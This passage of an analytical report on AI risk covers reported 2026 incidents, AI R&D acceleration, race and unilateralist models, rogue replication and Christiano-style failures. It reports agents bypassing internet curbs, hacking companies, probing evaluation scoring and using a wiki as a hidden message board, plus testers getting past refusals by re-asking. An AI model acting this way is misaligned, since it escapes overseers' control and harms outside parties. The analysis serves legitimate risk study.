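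- **OpenAI and government websites, summer.** The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), reported that the agents had probed US government sites. It is unclear whether their model was public.
- **OpenAI, 20 September.** An agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot that it was not supposed to reach, as the Press Trust of India described in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The version in training was not yet public. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.
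- **Google and Meta.** Reuters reported on 18 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The BBC reported that Meta's AI had hacked another company. Pistillo and colleagues do not say whether either system was the version on sale.

These incidents are good evidence that a system can act on the outside world before release. They are weaker evidence of misalignment, since several took place in tests that asked the agents to hack something. In the Hugging Face case, METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them. OpenAI did not want them to do that, but it is very different from trying to take over the company.

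None of the reports describes an agent that changed the training of its successor. Pistillo and colleagues class the incidents as "bounded" loss of control, meaning that they could do significant damage but people could contain them. The incidents provide some evidence about what an agent does with the access it has, but little about whether misalignment would build up from one generation to the next.

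These incidents also show how much outsiders depend on companies to disclose them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In September, *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about agents that had used a German wiki as a message board.

### Measuring what the best internal systems can do

For scenarios inside one company, the useful measures track frontier capability and the share of the company's research that AI does. The usual measures of capability are getting worse, partly because the systems are becoming too capable for them.

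METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a system completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. To estimate it, METR needs some tasks that the system can do and some that it can't. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, so METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 hours to 66. That interval is too wide to show whether Opus 4.6 had passed a danger threshold of, say, 40 hours. The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of roughly 16 hours, at the edge of what METR could measure, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. In a research update of 20 November, METR described the abilities that matter for AI research as rising fast and increasingly hard to measure.

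METR's time horizon also overstates what agents can do in ordinary research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that can be graded automatically, whereas real work is messier. It cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November, agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This suggests that agents reach 50% success on tasks of about that length or slightly shorter, far short of the 16 hours METR measured for an older model from another company.

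The comparison is rough because OpenAI's success rates depend on which tasks its staff give the agents. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved. If researchers give better agents harder tasks, the success rate will understate progress. Still, Naam's point is a good reason not to take "16 hours" to mean that an agent can replace a researcher for two days.

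The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score. Like other rankings of public models, it gives only a lower bound on the capability of the most capable internal models. Anthropic has its own version, which also covers models it has not released. The newsletter writer Zvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Adding the internal models makes that reading hard to defend.

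The **internal-public gap** is easiest to express in months, from the date a developer starts using a system to the date the public can use one as good. According to AI Futures Notes, Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it four months later. In November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had three newer unreleased models. Their training had ended in July, August–September and September–October, so at least one had been ready for more than three months.

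A gap that stays the same length in months can still grow in capability if progress speeds up. Epoch estimates that the public frontier has advanced 14 points a year since late 2024, so a four-month gap is about 4.7 points. If progress were twice as fast, the same gap would be about 9.3 points. A company may also test a trained model for weeks before giving it to staff, and outsiders often don't learn when the model was trained or when staff began using it.

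### Has AI already sped up AI research?

All the scenarios in this section assume that AI will speed up AI research substantially. For most of 2026, a simple objection was that nobody had found a sustained doubling in the pace of research at any laboratory. In late September, Anthropic's own estimate, in the safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the whole year.

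The reply is weaker now. On 5 November METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The figure on Anthropic's index was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but METR's overall estimate was less precise, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

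METR attributed about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On one reading, if Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2. Most of the help came from AI assisting people, and METR saw only signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It also found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

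This is the best evidence so far for the middle of these scenarios, but it has limits. According to Infobae, METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The doubling also covers only one year at one company. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025. That is only 17% faster than Epoch's 14 points a year, although the two figures cover different periods and sets of models.

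The two camps of forecasters disagree partly because they look at different measures. Zvi places the METR result several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% reliability has grown far more slowly than *AI 2027* projected. Test scores can improve twice as fast while agents remain unreliable on long, untidy projects. Agents' reliability on real research is probably more relevant to the misalignment cycle, because the cycle depends on a company trusting them with that research.

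### Figures that laboratories report about themselves

Much of the evidence about AI R&D automation comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic used a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and reported that the share of its work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the company's work was at or above the level where AI "collaborates", and Claude was not fully autonomous in any kind of work that Anthropic measured. When Anthropic published the ratings in September, it acknowledged that its own models had made them. If a model rates its own contribution inaccurately, the figure could change without any change in how people work.

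Staff estimates are weaker evidence. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. A worker's gain also differs from the company's. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole is only about twice as fast. So the polls are compatible with METR's estimate but don't support it much. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it similarly found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the sample size, the question wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys.

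Outside assessors do not fully solve this problem. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's November report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, and he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. His reason is fair, but the removal means readers have to trust METR's judgement on a question where METR itself is unsure.

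OpenAI publishes different figures, which makes the two companies hard to compare. Its median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. This shows that researchers want the agents, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* cautions that more activity does not by itself show faster scientific progress. OpenAI's staff say the main ideas behind its recent models still came mostly from people.

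The breakdown by type of work is more useful for judging the misalignment cycle. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 29% of those that involved building environments for training and testing models. An agent that wanted to influence its successor would probably do it through this last kind of work. The low success rate there doesn't rule out harm, since spoiling a test may be easier than building a good one, but it does suggest that people are still closely involved in this work and have to correct much of it.

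For the same reason, a company's share of AI-written code is weak evidence about the cycle. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how much computing power agents may use without approval, which decisions people will always make, and how often staff reject bad proposals planted as tests. This information would show how much influence agents have over their successors, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published it by the time of the Apollo report.

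## Scenarios that need several comparable developers

The misalignment cycle could happen entirely within one company, but other accounts of harm depend on how many companies can build such a system. Rivals may push one another to hurry, one careless developer may be enough to cause harm, models may leak from more places, and systems from different developers may interact. The number of developers matters at a different point in each account, and the last two depend less on a second developer than they seem to.

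### Competition that cuts spending on safety

If a laboratory spends another three months on testing, a rival may release first, so each laboratory tests less than it would like. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

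Skill can add up to μ points to a team's score, and dropping every precaution adds one point, so μ shows how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Cutting corners rarely decides the race when μ is 5 but often does when μ is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is a higher chance that its own AI fails, which matters only if it wins, so the cost is ε/n. The teams settle where the two are equal, at

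s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. The number of teams enters through the cost. With ten teams, a shortcut has a nine-in-ten chance of making no difference to the AI that gets built, so it looks cheap to the team taking it. It still improves that team's chance of winning by as much as it would against a single rival.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster at an enmity of 0.5:

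| Teams | μ = 1, nobody knows anything | μ = 1, each knows its own | μ = 1, all know all | μ = 5, each knows its own | μ = 5, all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 1.3% | 22% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% | 17% | 38% |

When skill matters little, adding teams always increases the risk. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The benefit does not last, because with ten teams even the most skilled team possible cuts corners a little.

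When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. It can be completely safe if that lead is at least e. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), so at μ = 5 it shrinks from 1.7 points with two teams to 0.45 with ten. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that knowing other teams' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. They note exceptions when both skill and enmity are low, one of which appears in the μ = 1 columns.

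AI laboratories probably have information somewhere between the last two kinds. They can learn a good deal about one another from rankings of public models, but not what their rivals are using internally.

The model contains no data about laboratories, so its percentages are useful only for comparing cases. It also describes a single race in which only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas the earlier formula 1 − (1 − p)^n covers failures at any laboratory. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every precaution slows development. A laboratory that finds precautions that slow it only slightly has less reason to drop them, however many rivals it has.

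### The least careful developer

The number of developers can matter even when nobody is racing. Suppose ten developers have similar models and each decides separately whether publishing its model's parameters would be safe. If nine decide against it and one goes ahead, the most optimistic developer has made the decision for everybody.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes this problem for agents who all want what is best for everyone. The true value of an initiative, V*, is unknown. Each agent estimates V* with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly acts 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − 0.84^N, which is 29% for two agents, about 50% for four and 82% for ten.

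One of their historical cases is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought secrecy was preventing public scrutiny of nuclear policy. A count of governments would have left out the magazine's staff, just as a count of AI developers leaves out an employee or thief who could publish a model against the developer's wishes.

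More agents also make good initiatives more likely to go ahead. If V* is +1, a lone agent goes ahead 84% of the time, and at least one of two agents does so 97% of the time. The curse is therefore a problem when the initiative is harmful.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that a similar problem arises when any one agent can block something, as with a treaty that every signatory must ratify. An agreement among ten laboratories to stop training above some level could fail because one refuses. So having more developers makes a reckless release more likely and an agreement to hold back less likely.

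The proposed remedy is for agents to lean towards what the group would decide. They can share information before acting, or require a higher estimate of an initiative's value as the number of agents grows. If the true values of initiatives are themselves spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, an agent should act only on estimates above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. Agents could also defer to laws or institutions, following the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

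*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, points out that they concede the historical record does not support their principle. This is a serious weakness in a general rule, since many people who acted against a consensus turned out to be right. Their argument is stronger when applied to the decision to publish a dangerous model, because nobody can take the model back if whoever published it was too optimistic.

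The agents in the model also make independent errors and have no private interests. AI developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors are probably similar. This makes it less likely that one developer is much more optimistic than the rest, but more likely that they all make the same mistake. Developers also earn money from releasing AI systems, which makes the most optimistic estimate less trustworthy than it would be in the model.

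The least careful developer also needs a capable system. If it is a year behind the leader, it makes its decision about a given capability a year later, and others have that year to prepare.

### Copies outside any developer's control

METR's 2024 work on rogue replication concerns AI systems that copy themselves and keep running without anyone in charge of them. In general terms, the scenario goes as follows:

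1. Copies of a model run on computers that its developer does not control, because the developer published the parameters, someone stole them, or the model copied itself out.
2. The copies earn or steal money.
3. They use the money to rent more computers and run more copies.
4. They avoid people's attempts to shut them down.

The number of developers matters at the first step because a model can get out of any of them. The scenario needs only one developer, although each additional one adds a chance of a leak. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says that AI R&D automation raises the risk that catastrophic capabilities spread through stolen models or models that copy themselves out.

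Growth after that depends on money. If a copy costs $50 a day to run and earns $60, the number of copies can grow by 20% a day and double in about four days. If it earns $40, the copies die out. These figures are invented, but they show how other developers could make the scenario less likely. If thirty companies sell cheap AI labour, a rogue copy offering the same labour earns little. Competition doesn't limit theft in this way, so the success of copies that steal would depend on how good the defences are.

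The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models carry out cyberattacks, and its results are relevant to both the cost of running copies and the difficulty of supervising them. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), one long attempt at attacking a simulated company network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $1.19 at advertised prices with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

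AISI explains that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's parameters permanently loses these options for that model. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model helped to develop exploits (code that uses a security flaw to break in) without any pushback.

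These tests are evidence about misuse, because a person told the model to attack. An obedient model would still be obedient after it was stolen. The rogue version also requires the copies to pursue an aim that nobody can correct, either because training produced one or because somebody started them and cannot recall them. Tests of hacking skill show whether the copies could get money and computers, but not whether they would try.

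### Systems from different developers

If several developers deploy comparably capable AI systems, those systems might fight or cooperate with each other. Conflict could harm bystanders, as when two trading systems drive a market into a crash. It could also protect people, since a system trying to remove a rival has a reason to expose the rival's harmful behavior. Cooperation against people is more worrying because it removes this protection.

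With n developers, n(n − 1)/2 pairs of systems could come into conflict or reach an understanding, which is one pair for two developers and 45 for ten. Whether more pairs are good or bad for people depends on how the systems behave towards one another, and there is very little evidence about that.

Neither outcome strictly requires a second developer. One company could sell the same model to two rival armies, each of which tells its copies to defeat the other's. Copies of one model can also cooperate, as about 700 of OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July. In September, an OpenAI agent contacted a chatbot outside its own training run, but sending it questions is far from making a joint plan with it.

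A second developer matters when one laboratory uses another's model to check its own. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of having an unintended aim that its developer has missed. If the causes are independent, there is a 1% chance that both systems have such an aim. If half of each system's risk comes from a shared cause, that chance rises to about 5%. A checker is therefore much less useful if both developers train their models in the same way. Even if both systems were misaligned, they would need compatible aims and some reason to trust each other before they could work together against the people checking them.

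### How more developers can lower the risk

The strongest reason for wanting several developers is to avoid concentrating power in one. If only one company has a system that does most of a researcher's work, outsiders have no comparable system with which to check its advice, or to counter it if it is misaligned or the company's managers abuse it. In *AI 2027*, officials defer to one company's system partly because they depend on it, and a second laboratory could have given them another opinion. Pilz and colleagues warn that a leader might also entrench its position through network effects and economies of scale, even after its technical advantage has shrunk.

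People also argue that more developers mean more defenders with good systems. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models to find security flaws before weaker models exploit them. A large company can also run more copies of a model than an attacker, which would help even if models stopped improving. But the advantage varies by field. For example, Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design.

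Defenders do not have a simple advantage in computer security either. According to Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and used a fix that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The defenders had found the flaws first, but publishing the fixes revealed where they were.

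The argument about defenders is mostly about access. A single developer could give every hospital and bank a good defensive system, but with several developers, no one company decides who gets a system, and a flaw in one company's system does not disable every defence at once. Open-weight models make access harder to take away. AISI notes that an organisation can run such a model privately, adapt it and rely on it not to change, and that some safety research, including AISI's own, needs access to the model's parameters.

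The benefits and dangers of adding developers probably grow at different rates. Going from one developer to three gives governments and customers an alternative and makes it harder for one company to dominate. Going from ten to thirty adds little to those benefits, but each of the twenty new developers could make a careless decision. If this is right, adding developers reduces the risk up to some number and increases it after that, though nobody has measured enough to say what the number is.

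### Counting models is not counting developers

The most common way to count is to set a threshold for the computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecast how many released models would exceed this threshold. The paper projected that the total computing power spent on AI would grow about 4.1-fold each year, assigned 30 to 40% of it to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

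The median forecast was 45 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025, 77 by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306 for 2028. The median forecast for new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run at the time stayed at 14 to 16 a year through 2028, with an interval of 6 to 35.

Both results describe the same future. As chips get cheaper, more models cross a fixed compute threshold, but the largest training run also grows, so the number of models close to it hardly changes. A writer can cite 165 to show rapid proliferation or 15 to show none. The count above a fixed threshold suits scenarios that depend on a fixed level of capability, and the count near the largest run suits scenarios about a race.

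Neither number is a count of developers. Between August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI alone released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If a typical developer released three near-frontier models a year, 15 models would mean five developers.

The forecast is also weak evidence that the number of developers will grow, because Kumar and Manning partly assumed that growth. One of their inputs is the largest model's share of all training computing power. If that share is 50%, at most two developers can train a model of that size, and if it is 5%, up to twenty can. They weighted this input towards smaller shares because they expected more developers to reach the frontier.

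The early figures fit the forecast well, but Kumar and Manning already had them when they wrote. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch had counted 24. By mid-April 2025 Epoch had counted 30. If that pace had continued, there would have been about 45 at the end of the year, the same as the median forecast.

Checking the later years is much harder, because developers no longer say how much computing power they use. The table behind Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis has no estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. To find large models from lesser-known laboratories, Epoch AI has looked for test scores at least as high as those of models known to be above the line. That method gets less reliable as training becomes more efficient, because a smaller model can reach the same score.

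A regulator that counts only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would include xAI's Grok 4 and miss Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index (147.4 and 148.2). Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 86 times as much, but it is speculative.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* instead labels a model "frontier" if, at its release, it was among the ten models trained with the most computing power. This keeps the list current, but the top ten is always the same size, so its size can't be used to tell whether more developers have reached the frontier.

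For most arguments about rivalry, it is better to count developers whose best model is within a stated distance of the leader's. In Epoch's May 2026 table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the best score, 159.4. At least four developers were within 5 points of it, including OpenAI itself (the others were Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta). Moonshot was also within 8 points, and Alibaba and Z.ai were within 10, which makes at least seven. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 5 points is about four months and 10 points is nearly nine, so there were at least four comparable developers if "comparable" means within four months of the leader, and at least seven if it means within nine.

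### Why cheaper training adds followers without removing the leader

Pilz and colleagues explain the difference between the two ways of counting with an access effect and a performance effect. They adapted both from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which described them for training data. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach, and the performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance.

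Suppose a leader spends $800 million on each training run, a smaller company spends $200 million and a small laboratory spends $25 million. Training efficiency doubles every year, and a dangerous ability appears at 1,600 units of training, where one unit is what $1 million buys in year 0. All the numbers are invented.

| Year | Cost of reaching 1,600 units | Leader | Smaller company | Small laboratory |
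|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,600 million | 800 | 200 | 25 |
| 1 | $800 million | **1,600** | 400 | 50 |
| 3 | $200 million | 6,400 | **1,600** | 200 |
| 6 | $25 million | 51,200 | 12,800 | **1,600** |

The falling cost in the second column is the access effect, and the rising figures for each developer are the performance effect. The number of developers with the dangerous ability rises from zero to three. But in every year only the leader is at the frontier, and its performance is four times that of the smaller company.

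The leader has long had far stronger systems by the time the small laboratory gets the ability. Those systems help if they can defend against the ability, but not if it favours attackers.

Pilz and colleagues point out several ways in which reality departs from such an example. Leaders have kept raising their spending, which widens the gap, and they keep their best methods secret, so followers do not get every gain in efficiency. Other factors help followers. A task may have a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then leaders have had almost no room to improve while followers catch up. When a strong model's parameters are published, a small laboratory gets the ability without paying for the training. Followers can also learn from the answers of released models.

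### How far behind the followers are

The best evidence on lag concerns open-weight models, because anyone can test them. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best closed models by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index. Its May 2026 analysis raised the estimate to four months, or 8 points. The difference is small enough that it may reflect when models happened to be released.

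AISI's July estimates of the lag, which cover only cyber skills, are longer. AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. On long simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI had found lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing.

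Epoch's later cyber measurement, from October 2026, found a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. It used different tests, so it does not show that the gap widened again, but it makes a steady narrowing less certain. In September, open-weight models were also about seven months behind on Epoch's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The four-month average therefore understates the lag in some skills, and a scenario about hacking should use the cyber figure.

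Measuring lag by matching models also gives only the age of the last closed model that a follower has caught up with, and reveals little about the newest closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates this with scores from the Artificial Analysis index, a ranking of public models. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. AISI similarly warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps it saw in closed models in April. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

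Suppose the longest task the leader's system can finish starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, and the follower is always four months behind.

| Months from now | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| 4 | 32 hours | 16 hours |
| 8 | 64 hours | 32 hours |
| 12 | 128 hours | 64 hours |

The follower always has half the leader's capability. The gap grows from 8 to 64 hours in a year, but the leader is the only developer with any given capability for exactly four months. For example, the leader reaches 32 hours in month 4 and the follower does in month 8. In general, if the lag is L months and capability doubles every D months, the follower has 2^(−L/D) of the leader's capability, and the leader is the only one with a given capability for L months. With a cyber lag of six and a half months and the same doubling time, the follower would have about a third of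 the leader's capability.

If progress sped up so that capability doubled every two months instead of every four, a follower four months behind would have only a quarter of the leader's capability. The leader would still be the only one with each new ability for four months. Defenders would have no less time to prepare for each ability, but they would have to prepare for twice as many doublings in the same period.

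After these four months, a second company also has the ability. If it publishes its model's parameters, anyone can download a model with that ability, but otherwise the public may not have access to it. When there are several followers, the leader is alone only until the first one catches up, so the average open-weight lag is a poor guide to how long a leader stays ahead of its closed rivals.

The calculation starts from the release date because that is when outsiders can test a model. If the leader used the system internally for three months before releasing it, it has been the only developer with the ability for seven months, and outsiders have known about it for only four. A leader could also use its lead for safety work. If it stopped improving its system for four months to study it, and the follower continued at the same pace, the two would be level at the end.

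## Scenarios that need wide use

A loop inside one laboratory, or a race between several, could go wrong while the public barely uses AI. In other scenarios, no single system is especially dangerous, and the risk comes from AI systems doing most of the work that a society depends on. Adoption data should be most relevant to these scenarios, though they depend more on what people hand over to AI than on how many people use it.

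### Christiano's two kinds of failure

The best-known account is a 2019 post, *What failure looks like*, by Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. It describes two failures that are easy to confuse.

Part I starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A police force can learn by trial and error how to lower the number of reported crimes, but not how to prevent crime, because nobody counts the crimes that go unreported. AI systems can try out far more strategies than people can, so they will get better at the measurable goal much faster. Christiano expects companies to raise profits by manipulating customers, and police to cut complaints by suppressing them. For a while people notice and choose better measures. Eventually choosing measures also becomes too complicated, so they give that job to AI systems, which again pursue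 something easy to measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer.

Part II is about systems that seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence for its own purposes has reason to score well, because that gets it more influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default. Testing for good behaviour can backfire, because it rewards systems that only appear to behave well.

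Influence-seeking systems make themselves useful while people can still replace them. Now and then one fails badly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Over time society automates so much that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures, and the systems no longer gain anything by behaving well. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. He also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens.

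In Part I, the systems pursue the measures people gave them, which are poor stand-ins for what people want, while in Part II they have aims nobody gave them. A perfect test for deceptive systems would remove most of the danger in Part II but do little about the danger in Part I.

Part I requires AI to steer society more than human judgement does, which would not happen if few institutions used AI. Voters and journalists could compare the few automated police forces with the others and notice a problem. Part II requires recovery to become impossible, but people could run a few broken systems by hand while they repaired them. Christiano writes that his account assumes "reasonably broad deployment". If progress were fast enough, he expects the same problems to occur inside one laboratory, so wide use is necessary only if AI has time to spread before it becomes very capable.

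Neither part needs several developers, and having many could help in Part II. Suppose AI runs ten critical functions, such as payments and water supply, and people can cope if up to three fail at once. In a crisis, each developer's systems have a 10% chance of failing, and if they fail, they fail everywhere.

| Developers | Functions each one supplies | Chance that four or more functions fail |
|---|---|---|
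| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 5 | 19% |
| 5 | 2 | 8.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.3% |

Going from one developer to two nearly doubles the risk, because the failure of either disables five functions, which is too many for society to survive. With five or ten developers, society can survive the failure of one. If AI ran only three of the functions, the risk would be zero with any number of developers. The example treats developers' faults as independent and leaves out the chain reaction that Christiano worries about, so the benefit of having ten developers is probably smaller than shown here.

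### Companies that trade without people

Andrew Critch told several versions of the production web story in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, before he and Russell included it in their classification. In one version, managers automate their jobs first, and the automated companies stop using banks. In another, engineers automate their jobs first. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up. All three end with companies that people can't stop.

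Critch thinks the details hardly matter, because competitors replace any firm that doesn't automate. He compares this with a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. Fixing or shutting down one software company would therefore not prevent the outcome, and a rule would work only if it covered all the competitors.

The companies at the end of the story are in materials, construction, utilities, freight and a few other industries, and they supply one another with everything they need. They could not do this if few firms used AI, because an automated builder that still buys its stone from a quarry run by people depends on those people, who can refuse to sell. So it matters which industries automate. A country that had automated all its restaurants, schools and hairdressers would have a very high adoption rate and no production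 web, while another might have one after automating six heavy industries, with an adoption rate close to zero.

Critch also tells a fast version in which wide use means wide trade with AI-run organisations. A company releases software that negotiates deals, and within 60 days dozens of organisations run on it without human managers. By day 150 they have business arrangements with almost every major company. Only a few dozen organisations are automated when this begins, but the scenario requires nearly everybody else to be willing to trade with them. A survey of firms' own AI use would miss a firm that doesn't use AI but whose biggest supplier is an AI system.

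Competition explains why firms would automate but not why they would harm people, since an automated firm that faithfully served its owners could compete just as well as one that didn't. The scenario therefore also requires the companies' aims to be wrong. Critch and Russell account for the wrong aims by having the software learn its objectives from the behaviour of human managers, in a form that nobody can read. They also cite a real case of unintended harm, the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off US share prices within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage because they still ran the exchanges.

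As the earlier test of this scenario found, one seller of the software would do, as long as the buyers competed with each other.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system ever seized power. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, and voting and consumer choice are only part of the reason. The larger part, they think, is that these systems need people:

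- Firms need workers and customers. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.
- States need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order.
- Ideas need people to spread them, so an ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out with them.

If AI can do all of this more cheaply, firms and states lose much of their reason to treat people well. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Norway fits the comparison poorly, since it earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army.

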